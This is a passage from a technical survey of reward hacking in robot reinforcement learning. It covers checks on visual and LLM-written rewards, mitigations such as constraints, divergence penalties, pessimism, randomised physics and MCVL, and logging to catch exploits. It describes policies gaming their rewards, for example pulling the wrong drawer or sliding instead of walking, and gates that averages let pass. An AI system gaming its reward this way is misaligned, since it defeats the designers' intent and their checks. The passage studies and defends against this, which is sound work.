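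In that last case, the mean over all rollouts was only .34, so comparing the wrong stacks with all rollouts would have raised a false alarm. To choose the right comparison, an engineer has to know how the starting policy picks a cube, which the reward scores alone don't show.

### A check on the starting policy

The tilt uses only rollouts of the starting policy, so an engineer can apply it before any reinforcement learning. The check that Luo and colleagues propose has four steps:

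1. Run the starting policy on the conditions that will later serve for evaluation.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the candidate reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object rollouts average more than the rollouts they compete with.

The check took between 120 and 512 rollouts in these studies, whereas a single training run used 5,040. If no simulator can supply the labels, a person can label the rollouts by watching the videos. Robometer would also have failed the check on videos of the starting policy's 120 hardware trials, where it gave wrong-object failures an average score of .59, compared with .10 across all trials.

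The table gives the results of all nine studies. The comparison column contains the mean over all rollouts for the drawer task and over correct stacks for the stacking task.

| Study | Wrong-object mean | Comparison | Flag | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | .61 | .32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | .95 | .79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's published training recipe | .70 | .63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
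| Drawer, Robometer, different starting policy | .70 | .34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | .19 | .27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | .67 | .55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | .52 | .73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy in second position | about .45 | .67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | .01 | .55 | No | 20% → 0% |

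The visual reward produced more wrong-object failures than training on the true outcome did in all five flagged studies, and in none of the other four. Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training, all except those for the two drawer studies with the original Robometer reward. All nine predictions were correct, which is encouraging, but the studies cover only two tasks and several share a starting policy, so they are not nine independent tests.

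The check predicts the direction of a change better than its size. By reweighting the actual rollouts from the first drawer study, Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points, but the average rise over eight runs was 10.2. For a different reward, based on a classifier trained to recognise success, they predicted a 33-point rise in success, but training produced a rise of 16. Reweighting can only change how often existing behaviours occur, while training also creates new ones. The training method also limited the size of each update instead of applying the exact penalty in the formula.

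This method can't score an exploit that never appears in the starting policy's rollouts. Anyone who suspects such an exploit can script it and compare its score with the same mean. A score above the mean shows that the policy would gain reward by using the exploit, but not whether training would lead the policy to discover it.

Someone also has to name the class of failure in advance, or the labels in step 2 won't separate it from the rest. Watching the highest-scoring rollouts may help reveal it. Luo and colleagues pooled 20,992 rollouts from the second drawer study's starting policy and the policies trained from it, and 13 of the 16 with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures. Most of those rollouts came from trained policies, so the pattern might have been less clear in rollouts from the starting policy alone.

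### Repairing the reward by re-rendering

A flagged reward needs changing. Luo and colleagues removed the source of the wrong-object rollouts' score, which was the visible movement of an object that the instruction didn't name. Training more gently would not have helped here, because wrong-object failures had already increased at the earliest checkpoint and kept increasing as the policy moved further from its starting point.

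After each rollout, they restored the simulator to its state at each of the eight frames and moved the unnamed objects back to where they had started. They then re-rendered the frames and gave them to Robometer with the original instruction. If the arm had pulled out the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer in its original position, and the rollout looked like an ordinary failure.

In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, three runs with the re-rendered reward produced no wrong stacks by the end, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as with the true outcome. The physical robot had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training. Re-rendering the images without resetting the objects did not help,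 so the improvement came from the reset.

Luo and colleagues tried two simpler repairs, and both failed. The first subtracted the score that a rollout received when the instruction named the upper drawer, but this ranked wrong-object failures above successes. The second gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. The starting policy had nudged another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and after training it succeeded only 25 times in 512.

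Re-rendering requires a simulator and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It also hides the robot's effects on all other objects. A policy could knock over a glass beside the cabinet without losing any reward, because the new images would show the glass upright. If such side effects matter, the reward needs a separate term for them. The method also wouldn't suit a task that requires moving an unnamed obstacle, since the images would show the obstacle in its original position.

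### Rewards written by a language model

Since 2023, several groups have used language models to write candidate rewards as code, and a search to choose among them. The search compares candidates by a score which, like the rewards themselves, is a proxy for the intended behaviour.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code without its reward. Their search repeated four steps:

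1. The language model writes 16 reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each one that runs.
3. A *fitness function* supplied with the task scores the trained policies.
4. The language model receives the best reward, its score and a log of how each term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds. The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the 29 simulated tasks, as measured by the fitness functions.

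This puts one optimisation inside another. Training finds a policy that scores well on the reward, while the outer search finds a reward whose policy scores well on the fitness function. If the fitness function were Sims's ground velocity, the language model might write a sensible reward for stepping, and the search would discard it for any reward whose policy scored higher by falling over. As in best-of-N, a rare exploit becomes likely once there are enough candidates. If one in 100 candidates exploits the fitness function and such candidates always score highest, a search through 80 independent candidates has a 55% chance of returning one.

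Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fitness function may not match what people want. To test this, they had a person describe in words what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and the language model used the description to revise the reward. They then showed 20 people videos of the policy trained on the revised reward and of one trained on the best reward from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the policy based on human feedback, although it made the humanoid run a little more slowly.

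Many of the rewards from the search correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and a few correlated negatively while scoring much better on the fitness function. Ma and colleagues interpret this as the discovery of new design principles, but the same result could also occur if the policy exploited a flaw in the fitness function. Distinguishing the two requires watching the robot or measuring something other than the fitness score.

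Knox and colleagues' warning about trial and error applies here too, since the search tunes the reward to whatever works with one training algorithm. A lucky run can also mislead the search. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) scores a reward by the highest success rate reached during training, so a reward whose policy briefly reaches 90% and then collapses gets the same score as one whose policy stays there. *R²E* (2026) keeps a permanent pool of the best-scoring rewards for later rounds to build on. This stabilises the search, but if the metric has a gap, the pool will also preserve rewards that score well because of it.

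Training a policy for every candidate reward takes a lot of computation, so *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) starts with a test that needs no training. The robot has to reach a goal through a crowd. *EvoNav* ranks stored rollouts by fixed rules that put success first, then progress, then collisions, and checks how closely each candidate reward reproduces that order. This automates the scripted test. The search then trains small policies for the evolved candidates, and finally full ones.

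The agreement score is a *rank correlation*, which is 1 when two orders match exactly. Like the AUROC, it can stay high despite a rare mistake. If a reward ranks the worst of 100 rollouts first and orders the other 99 perfectly, the correlation is still .94, even though the worst rollout could be the exploit.

*EvoNav* raised the success rate to 93.2%, compared with 89.4% for a human-designed reward and 86.7% for the *Eureka* method. But it scored worse than the human-designed reward on intruding on people's space, at 7.71 against 4.18 (lower is better). The ranking rules did not mention personal space, which may explain part of the difference, though later stages of the search also used other measures.

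Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied faults in rewards written by language models, mainly in small grid worlds with keys and doors. The two most common were bonuses that the agent could keep collecting and misunderstandings of the simulator's data. They trained an agent briefly on each reward and flagged the reward if the agent's average score was above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of its attempts succeeded. The language model then received the warning and revised its code.

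On one task with a key and a locked door, this procedure reached 97.6% success, compared with 2.3% without any shaping. Much of the gain may have come from telling the language model about common faults. When the model also had that advice for its first attempt, revision had no statistically reliable benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks. The flag also raised false alarms on running-robot tasks, which have no simple definition of success.

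Some recent systems also use a language model to write the metric. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, have language models derive performance measures from a task description and use them to choose among the rewards. They report results as good as *Eureka*'s or better, although the average candidate failed and they needed several runs to find a good one. In an October 2026 comparison, *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build both the task environment and the evaluator, and fixed them before the reward search began. Fixing the evaluator keeps the search from changing its own target, but it doesn't correct a misunderstanding that the language model has written into both the reward and the evaluator, such as using the height of a brick's bottom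 face as the height of the brick. A person's ranking of scripted behaviours can reveal that kind of error because it doesn't come from the language model.

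## Changing the training so that exploits gain less

Tests before training catch only the exploits that someone suspected or that the starting policy already performs. An engineer can also change the training so that an exploit nobody caught earns less than the intended behaviour or never enters the training data. Which change helps depends on where the gap is.

### Limits instead of fixed penalties

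Suppose a simulated humanoid has 20 seconds to move forward. Walking earns 100 points, and sliding along on its hips earns 160. The designer measures a *cost*, the number of seconds in which anything except a foot touches the ground. The cost is 0 for walking and 20 for sliding. A fixed penalty of 2 points per second of cost reduces the score for sliding by 40 points to 120, which is still higher than the 100 for walking.

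To choose a large enough penalty, the designer would have to know how much the exploit can earn. *Constrained reinforcement learning* needs only a limit on the cost. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be a policy's expected reward, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cost and $d$ the limit. The problem is then to

$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

A common solution keeps the penalty but adjusts its weight $\lambda$, known as a *Lagrange multiplier*, during training. It repeats two steps:

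1. Improve the policy on $J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$.
2. Measure the policy's cost and update the weight, with step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,[J_C(\pi) - d]\right).$$

The weight rises as long as the cost exceeds the limit. In the table, the weight starts at 2, the penalty that failed, with a limit of 2 seconds and $\eta = 0.05$. The table assumes that each round of training finds the better of the two behaviours.

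| Round | Weight $\lambda$ | Walking | Sliding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 100 | 120 | Slides |
| 2 | 2.9 | 100 | 102 | Slides |
| 3 | 3.8 | 100 | 84 | Walks |
| 4 | 3.7 | 100 | 86 | Walks |
| 12 | 2.9 | 100 | 102 | Slides |

Walking keeps the constrained time below the limit, so the penalty weight falls by 0.1 per round until sliding again scores higher than walking. From then on, the humanoid slides in one round out of ten, and the constrained time averages exactly 2 seconds. Real training changes a policy more gradually, but the weight can still oscillate.

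The limit applies to the average over rollouts, so a policy that slides in one rollout out of ten satisfies it and earns 106 points, more than a policy that always walks. To rule out the exploit entirely, a designer has to set the limit to zero.

In *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues removed the reward and trained a six-wheeled robot with telescopic legs to stand up using constraints alone. The multipliers on the constraints replaced the weights in an ordinary reward. Five hand-written rewards had failed on this task, though the team doesn't claim that every reward would fail. The policy trained in simulation stood the real robot up from all 19 starting poses the team tried.

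Their tests also show that when one quantity is limited, a search can exploit another that isn't. Without a limit on body contact, the robot's body touched the floor 0.5% of the time, and its leg joints reached 3.0 radians per second. Adding the contact limit reduced contact to 0.1%, but the joints reached 8.9 radians per second. A limit on joint speed reduced that to 1.1 radians per second, but contact rose to 1.0%. These are averages of only ten runs, so the small changes in contact may be noise.

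*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) also adapts the weights of penalty terms for walking robots. *LoComposition* (2026) uses constraints to set operating limits for a four-legged robot without prescribing its gait.

### Ending the reward when a limit is broken

Another way to enforce a limit is to cut off later reward when the robot breaks it. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm this way. The robot had 10 seconds to bring its gripper to a target up to 2.5 metres away, under lunar gravity. At each time step, the training algorithm calculates

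$$\delta = \max_i\ p_i \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0, c_i)}{c_i^{\max}}\right),$$

where $c_i$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running estimate of the largest excess seen in training, and $p_i$ sets how strict the limit is. The algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by $1-\delta$, as if the rollout had ended with probability $\delta$.

For *soft* limits, such as those on speed and motor torque, $p_i$ rose to 0.25 during training. At that value, ten time steps at the worst violation leave $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, of the later reward. For *hard* limits, such as those on falls and violent impacts, $p_i$ was 1, so a single violation could remove all later reward.

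Multiplying the reward in this way weakens any penalties it contains. Suppose a violent movement earns 2 points for the task and loses 3 for motor power, a total of −1. If the movement also triggers a full termination, the total becomes zero, so the robot scores one point more by breaking the limit. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues replaced each penalty on a quantity $\psi$ with a positive reward, $\exp(-\psi/\mu)$, which is largest when $\psi$ is zero. With no negative rewards left, a violation can only lower the total. But a motionless robot collects most of these positive terms, just as it would collect a survival bonus, so the scripted behaviours used to test such a reward should include staying still.

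They also trained policies without some of the soft limits to see what the limits contributed. The table gives the percentage of time each policy spent over a limit in 5,000 rollouts on easy ground.

| Limit | All limits | No speed limit | No posture limit | No soft limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 13.92 |
| Body speed | 11.58 | 21.79 | 12.78 | 22.66 |
| Leg posture | 6.45 | 7.94 | 52.91 | 38.60 |
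| Foot slip | 2.52 | 2.53 | 2.75 | 4.27 |

The policy with all the limits never violated a hard limit in these rollouts. Gripper accuracy stayed about the same when the soft limits were removed, so the overloaded knees would not have shown up in the task score.

The body exceeded its speed limit 11.58% of the time because the limit conflicted with the task. At 0.25 m/s, the robot covers 2.5 metres in 10 seconds, so it had to move at the limit throughout to reach the furthest targets. A policy will break a soft limit when the extra reward exceeds the expected loss. The table doesn't show how far the robot exceeded each limit.

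Terminations add very little computation, whereas multiplier methods usually need a separate value estimate for each constraint. But terminations failed on the standing-up task that Ishihara and colleagues studied. This may be because several of the task's constraints applied only at the final time step, when there is no later reward to lose.

Both methods depend on correct measurements. In Feldt's aircraft simulator, a limit on the hook's force would not have stopped the exploit, because the program recorded the excessive force as zero.

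### Staying close to a base policy

Constraints also require someone to know what to limit, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that this moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints. They instead start from a base policy that behaves acceptably and penalise the new policy for visiting situations the base policy seldom reaches.

Under one definition, a reward is a reasonable proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is above zero across the states and actions that the base policy visits. *Reward hacking* then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, but this correlation breaks down when an automated car blocks a slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do.

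The result depends on the choice of base policy. If the base policy makes a humanoid fall over immediately, a policy that makes it slide on its hips might earn more true reward and so not count as hacking, even if the designer wanted it to walk.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Call the rescaled proxy $\tilde z$ and the rescaled true reward $z$. The proxy then splits into a part that follows the true reward and an unrelated part $e$:

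$$\tilde z = r z + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;e.$$

Under the base policy, $e$ averages zero. A new policy can raise that average only by visiting different states or taking different actions. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that the new policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later time counting for less, and $\mu_0(s,a)$ the base policy's share. The *chi-squared divergence* between them is

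$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{[\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a)]^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of $e$ under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If the new policy gains $\tilde\Delta$ on the rescaled proxy, its gain $\Delta$ on the rescaled true reward therefore satisfies

$$\Delta \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 0.4 and $\chi^2 = 0.25$, the true reward rises by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If the policy moves to $\chi^2 = 1$ for the same proxy gain, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which needs to be larger when the correlation is weaker.

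Language-model training usually penalises changes in actions rather than changes in visited states. In a long control task, small changes in action can add up. Suppose a base policy steps left or right with equal probability, and a new one steps right 55% of the time. After 1,000 steps, the new policy is on average 100 steps to the right, more than three standard deviations from the base policy's average position. In a simulated diabetes treatment, policies that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties based only on actions fail to guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

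A robot's visited states are too numerous to count, so their algorithm estimates the divergence:

1. Collect rollouts from the base policy and the current policy.
2. Train a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell which policy each state and action came from.
3. Subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the discriminator becomes more confident that a state and action came from the current policy.
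4. Update the policy on the adjusted reward and repeat.

They tested the algorithm on three of the tasks from Pan and colleagues, with patient health as the true reward in the insulin task, and on a grid world. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the traffic and insulin values in thousands. Both penalties use $\chi^2$.

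| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The penalty on states and actions closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the epidemic task. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward. A designer who has only the proxy could not choose the strength this way. Measuring the correlation also requires the true reward, although a designer could estimate the correlation by having people score a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

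Sometimes no penalty strength works. Suppose the base policy earns 10, the intended behaviour earns 20 at a distance of 2 from the base policy, and an exploit earns 50 at a distance of 4. The intended behaviour beats the base policy only if the penalty is below 5 per unit of distance, and beats the exploit only if it is above 15. If the exploit were at a distance of 10, any penalty between 3.75 and 5 would work. The method therefore suits cases where the exploit is much further from the base policy than the intended behaviour is.

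Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for a workable penalty strength in four grid worlds. When they derived policies from the learned values by a soft choice among actions, a workable strength existed in all ten runs of one grid world and in no runs of the other three. When the policies took the best action 95% of the time, a workable strength existed in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the grid world. They were comparing the penalty with their own method, and they scored existing policies instead of training new ones with the penalty.

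A policy can also exploit a reward while staying close to the base policy, as the drawer-opening robot did by pulling the wrong drawer more often.

### Pessimism about a learned model

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, reduce what a policy can earn in situations that a learned model's recordings don't cover. Both train several networks on the same recordings and estimate how uncertain each prediction is, for example from how much the networks disagree. MOPO then trains the policy inside the model on the reward

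$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is the uncertainty and $\lambda$ its weight. MOReL instead ends the rollout with a low reward when the disagreement passes a threshold.

Suppose one plan has a predicted return of 10 points and a total uncertainty of 0.1, and another has a predicted return of 18 and an uncertainty of 2. If we subtract $\lambda$ times the uncertainty from each return, the first plan scores higher when $\lambda = 5$ (9.5 to 8), but the second scores higher when $\lambda = 2$ (14 to 9.8).

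A large enough $\lambda$ gives a guarantee, provided that the uncertainty estimate is good. Suppose that replacing the real next state with the predicted one never overstates the policy's future reward by more than $k\,u(s,a)$. The errors along a rollout then add up to at most the sum of these amounts, each discounted by one extra step, so

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(r_t - \gamma k\,u(s_t,a_t)\right)\right].$$

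With $\lambda = \gamma k$, the penalised score never exceeds what the policy would earn in reality, so the policy can't inflate its score by exploiting the model.

In practice $k$ is unknown. Networks trained on the same faulty recordings, such as the mismatched images in the Wall task, can also make the same wrong prediction. The penalty that Tian and colleagues used in that task could complement pessimism, because it tests whether a prediction is consistent rather than familiar.

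Ending a rollout early can create a new exploit if the final reward is too high. For example, if a robot loses a point per second until it reaches its goal, it can avoid further losses by triggering an early end with a reward of zero. The final reward has to be lower than any return expected from continuing.

Pessimism requires training several networks, and it penalises good behaviour that is missing from the recordings. It is more selective than the safe horizon in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which would shorten planning even where the model is accurate.

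### Randomised physics and noise

A simulator written by hand has no uncertainty estimate, but an engineer can change its settings between rollouts. Before each rollout, *domain randomisation* draws the friction, masses, delays and other parameters, together written $\xi$, from chosen ranges. Training then maximises the average score over all the draws:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right].$$

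The idea is older than the current methods. Sofge, Potter and colleagues (2007) recount in *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* that Grefenstette and co-workers found too much sensor noise better than too little, because it favoured more general solutions. In 1995, Jakobi and co-workers showed that very high noise is also harmful, because evolution can find controllers that rely on it. For example, a robot might depend on random wheel movements to free itself from corners, and get stuck on a real floor. The remedy was to identify the features that matter for the task, and to vary the simulation so that controllers ignore the irrelevant ones and cope with changes in the relevant ones.

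Suppose an exploit earns 50 points when the friction coefficient is within 0.01 of 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while the intended gait always earns 10. With friction fixed at 0.8, the exploit scores higher. If friction is sampled uniformly between 0.3 and 1.25, the exploit works in only 2.1% of rollouts and averages about 1 point.

The average can still favour a rare exploit if its reward is large enough. At 1,000 points per success, this one would average 21 and win. Faulty physics can produce such scores by throwing a robot across the room, so it makes sense to cap the reward as well. A policy that can sense the friction could also exploit the simulator when the friction allows it and walk normally otherwise.

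Randomisation does not help against an error that every version of the simulator shares. For example, varying the friction would not have stopped the hide-and-seek agents from riding on boxes. Randomisation can affect such an exploit only if it varies the faulty part of the program, for instance by switching between physics engines.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues followed current practice in training a lunar robot. They varied the static friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1.25, changed the body's mass by up to 5 kg, delayed commands by up to 40 milliseconds, and added noise to the observations. They trained the policy on rigid ground and tested it on soft ground, where the robot's feet could sink. On easy terrain, the gripper's average error was 3.2 cm. Soil density made little difference, except on steep hills, where loose soil added about 2 cm to the error.

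A kind of variation left out of training can serve as a held-out check. Here the check covered only the contact settings of a single simulator, so it could not reveal an error shared by the soft and rigid versions.

Drawing random parameters adds almost no computation to each rollout, but a policy that has to work across a wide range may need longer training and perform worse at any one setting. Narrowing the ranges to recover that performance may also bring back an exploit.

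### Refusing to learn from suspicious rewards

Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), the method that Opryshko and colleagues propose, leaves the reward and the physics unchanged and controls which experiences the policy learns from. Many algorithms store *transitions*, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward received and the next state, and train on random samples of them. MCVL decides whether to store each new transition:

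1. Before the main training, fit a reward model and a value estimate to a set of transitions that contains no exploits.
2. When a new reward differs from the model's prediction by more than a threshold, make two copies of the learner.
3. Train both copies for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without it.
4. Run the two resulting policies and score them with the current reward model and value estimate.
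5. Store the transition if the policy trained with it scores at least as well. Otherwise, discard it and restart the rollout.

The score adds up the model's predicted rewards $\hat R$ for $n$ steps and uses the value estimate $\hat Q$ for the rest:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t \hat R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n \hat Q(s_n,a_n)\right].$$

In one grid world, an agent has to push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a false bonus of 5. The reward model was trained without this bonus. A copy of the agent trained with the bonus learns to keep returning to the cell, which pushes the box down, so the reward model gives this behaviour a low score. In a version where collecting the bonus did not interfere with pushing the box up, MCVL accepted every transition.

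Both copies need enough training to show how a transition affects the policy. After a single update the policy has barely changed, and by the time it changes, the learner's estimates already favour the exploit. In the grid worlds, each copy trained for 5,000 steps.

If $\hat J$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true return for both policies, accepting a transition lowers the true return of the resulting policy by at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with leaving the transition out. With the grid-world settings of $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$, an error of 0.1 in every predicted reward can by itself add 1.6 to $\varepsilon$. The estimate also has to be accurate for the policy that pursues the bonus, but the initial data may not cover that policy's behaviour. Small losses could also build up over many accepted transitions.

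Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on three simulated robots, to which they had added false bonuses that imitate tampering or faulty sensors.

| Robot | False bonus | Condition | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, a two-joint arm | 50 points, once | The tip stays in one small area for 15 steps | 1.8 times |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 10 times the contact force | High contact force and high speed | 3.0 times |
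| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 1 point per millimetre of depth | The front tip is low and speed is high | 4.2 times |

Over ten runs per robot, MCVL performed about as well as a learner that never received the bonus, while a learner trained the ordinary way exploited the bonus. The last column compares the training times of MCVL and ordinary training.

A simpler method did almost as well. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial training and let the policy learn from its predictions, without checking any transitions. This matched the learner without the bonus on all three robots and on two of the four grid worlds. But in one run on Ant, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, and its predicted reward rose far above any reward it could actually get. Checking transitions clearly helped in one grid world, where the frozen model led to exploitation. For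 the robots, most of the benefit seems to come from never learning that the bonus exists.

The robots' initial data came from random movements in the same simulator that contained the bonuses. It was free of exploits because each bonus required a combination of conditions that random movements seldom produce. Initial data from Sims's tall creatures would have contained the exploit, because a tower needs no skill to fall over. When Opryshko and colleagues skipped the initial training in the box-pushing task, MCVL did no better than ordinary training.

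The MCVL paper also acknowledges that the method would not have stopped the boat in its lagoon if the reward model had learned that hitting targets is good. Nor would it stop a swimmer that gains speed from faulty physics, because the reward model correctly gives high reward for speed and the simulator's output shows that the swimmer is fast.

These methods can be combined, as in the lunar robot's training, which used both limits and randomised physics. The table shows which kind of gap each method suits.

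| Method | Kind of gap | What it needs | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints and terminations | The reward omits a known, measurable harm | A reliable measurement and a limit | Harms that nobody listed |
| Staying near a base policy | The reward is sound for ordinary behaviour but fails elsewhere | An acceptable base policy | Exploits that the base policy already uses |
| Pessimism | A learned model is wrong in unfamiliar situations | A good uncertainty estimate | Errors that all the networks share |
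| Randomised physics | An exploit depends on exact physical settings | Ranges that include the faulty setting | Errors in every version of the simulator |
| MCVL | A sensor or reward channel pays a rare false bonus | Initial data free of exploits | Exploits that the reward model already values |

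## Monitoring a run and deciding when to stop

Every method in the last section lets some exploits through, so an engineer still has to watch for them while the policy trains. The reward curve is not enough to detect them, because it rises whether the policy learns the task or learns to exploit the reward.

### What to log

The most useful addition is a held-out check, a test of the intended outcome that is never used in training. For a walking robot, it could measure the distance covered with only the feet touching the ground. For the drawer-opening arm, Luo and colleagues used the simulator's record of how far each drawer had moved. The check should run at regular intervals, always from the same starting conditions and at the same difficulty.

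The check also needs to come from a different source than the reward. Robometer, the visual reward model in the drawer study, estimates the probability that a rollout succeeded, and its published training recipe ends a rollout when that estimate passes 0.6. On one set of drawer rollouts, the estimate passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes. If wrong-object failures had replaced real successes during training, the number of detected successes would therefore have risen.

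Logging each reward term separately shows where the total comes from. In the brick-stacking example, an arm that flipped the brick earned 32.5 points, all from the lifting term. That total looks like progress, but a separate curve for the stacking term would have stayed at zero. The log should also include the average rollout length, because a survival bonus grows with it.

The share of time a physical quantity spends at its limit is more informative than its average. The log should cover each joint's angle, speed and torque, and in a simulator also the contact depth and any energy that didn't come from the motors. For Bora's humanoid with the twisted waist, a plot of the waist angle would have been a flat line at the joint's limit.

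Videos can reveal exploits that nobody thought to measure, but if 5% of rollouts contain an exploit, 20 videos picked at random will miss it 36% of the time. The highest-scoring rollouts are more likely to show it, because training reinforces behaviour that scores well. An exploit that scores about the same as success may not be among the top scorers, so it makes sense to watch a few rollouts from each part of the score range, plus a few random ones to judge how common each behaviour is. Saving the simulator's state along with the video lets the engineer replay a suspicious rollout with a shorter time step or in another physics engine.

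### Signs of an exploit and their honest causes

None of the usual warning signs proves that a policy has found an exploit. For each sign, the table gives another possible cause and a way to test for it.

| Sign | Possible exploit | Honest cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward jumps suddenly | The policy has found a loophole | The robot has learned to stay up, or the task has become easier | See whether the held-out check jumps too |
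| Reward rises while the check falls | The policy gives up the outcome for a higher score | The check is noisy, or covers conditions that training has not reached | Repeat the check with more rollouts, including some under training conditions |
| One term dominates the total | The policy earns that term repeatedly | The policy has learned the first stage of the task but not the next | Watch how it earns the term, and see whether later terms start to grow |

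Restarting training from a saved policy can unintentionally make the task easier. Many robots train on a *curriculum*, which makes the task harder as the policy improves. Bora trained the humanoid in stages, and restarting reset the curriculum because the saved file did not include its level. One stage had reached walking speeds of 1.7 m/s, but the next began at 1.0 m/s and did not raise the speed for 2,000 iterations. The terrain also became easier. The score for following speed commands rose from 0.717 at the end of the earlier stage to 0.758 at the end of the later one, but the slower speeds may explain some of the increase. Bora recommends saving the curriculum level with the policy and comparing stages only on a fixed set of conditions.

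### A skill that an average could not detect

In the same study, misleading measurements repeatedly made the robot appear to have a skill it lacked. All the results are from one training lineage in simulation, but most of the errors come from arithmetic and would apply to other robots too.

The humanoid had to follow a reference motion that lifted one leg. The curriculum began with a small lift and increased it whenever the robot passed a *gate*, a test that decides whether to move to the next level. The gate averaged the errors in the joint angles over all $n$ joints and all $T$ time steps of the motion:

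$$\bar e = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|e_j(t)|.$$

The robot passed if this average was below a threshold $\tau$ of 0.25 radians, or about 14°.

Suppose that one joint misses its target by at most $e^*$ during a fraction $\rho$ of the motion, and that every other error is at most $\epsilon$. The miss adds at most $\rho T e^*$ to the double sum, and everything else adds at most $nT\epsilon$. Dividing by $nT$ gives

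$$\bar e \le \frac{\rho e^*}{n} + \epsilon.$$

The robot therefore passes whenever

$$e^* < \frac{n(\tau-\epsilon)}{\rho}.$$

If one of ten joints misses its target for 30% of the motion and there are no other errors, the gate accepts a miss of up to $10 \times 0.25/0.3$, or about 8.3 radians. That is more than a full turn, which no leg joint can make. Even if every other error were 0.1 radians, the gate would accept a miss of up to 5 radians.

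In training, the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59° (1.03 radians), but the robot kept passing because its average error, logged at 0.06 to 0.07 radians, was far below the threshold. If the miss had lasted 30% of the motion, it would have added only 0.03 radians to that average. A rule against falling didn't catch this either, because a robot that keeps both feet on the ground is in no danger of falling.

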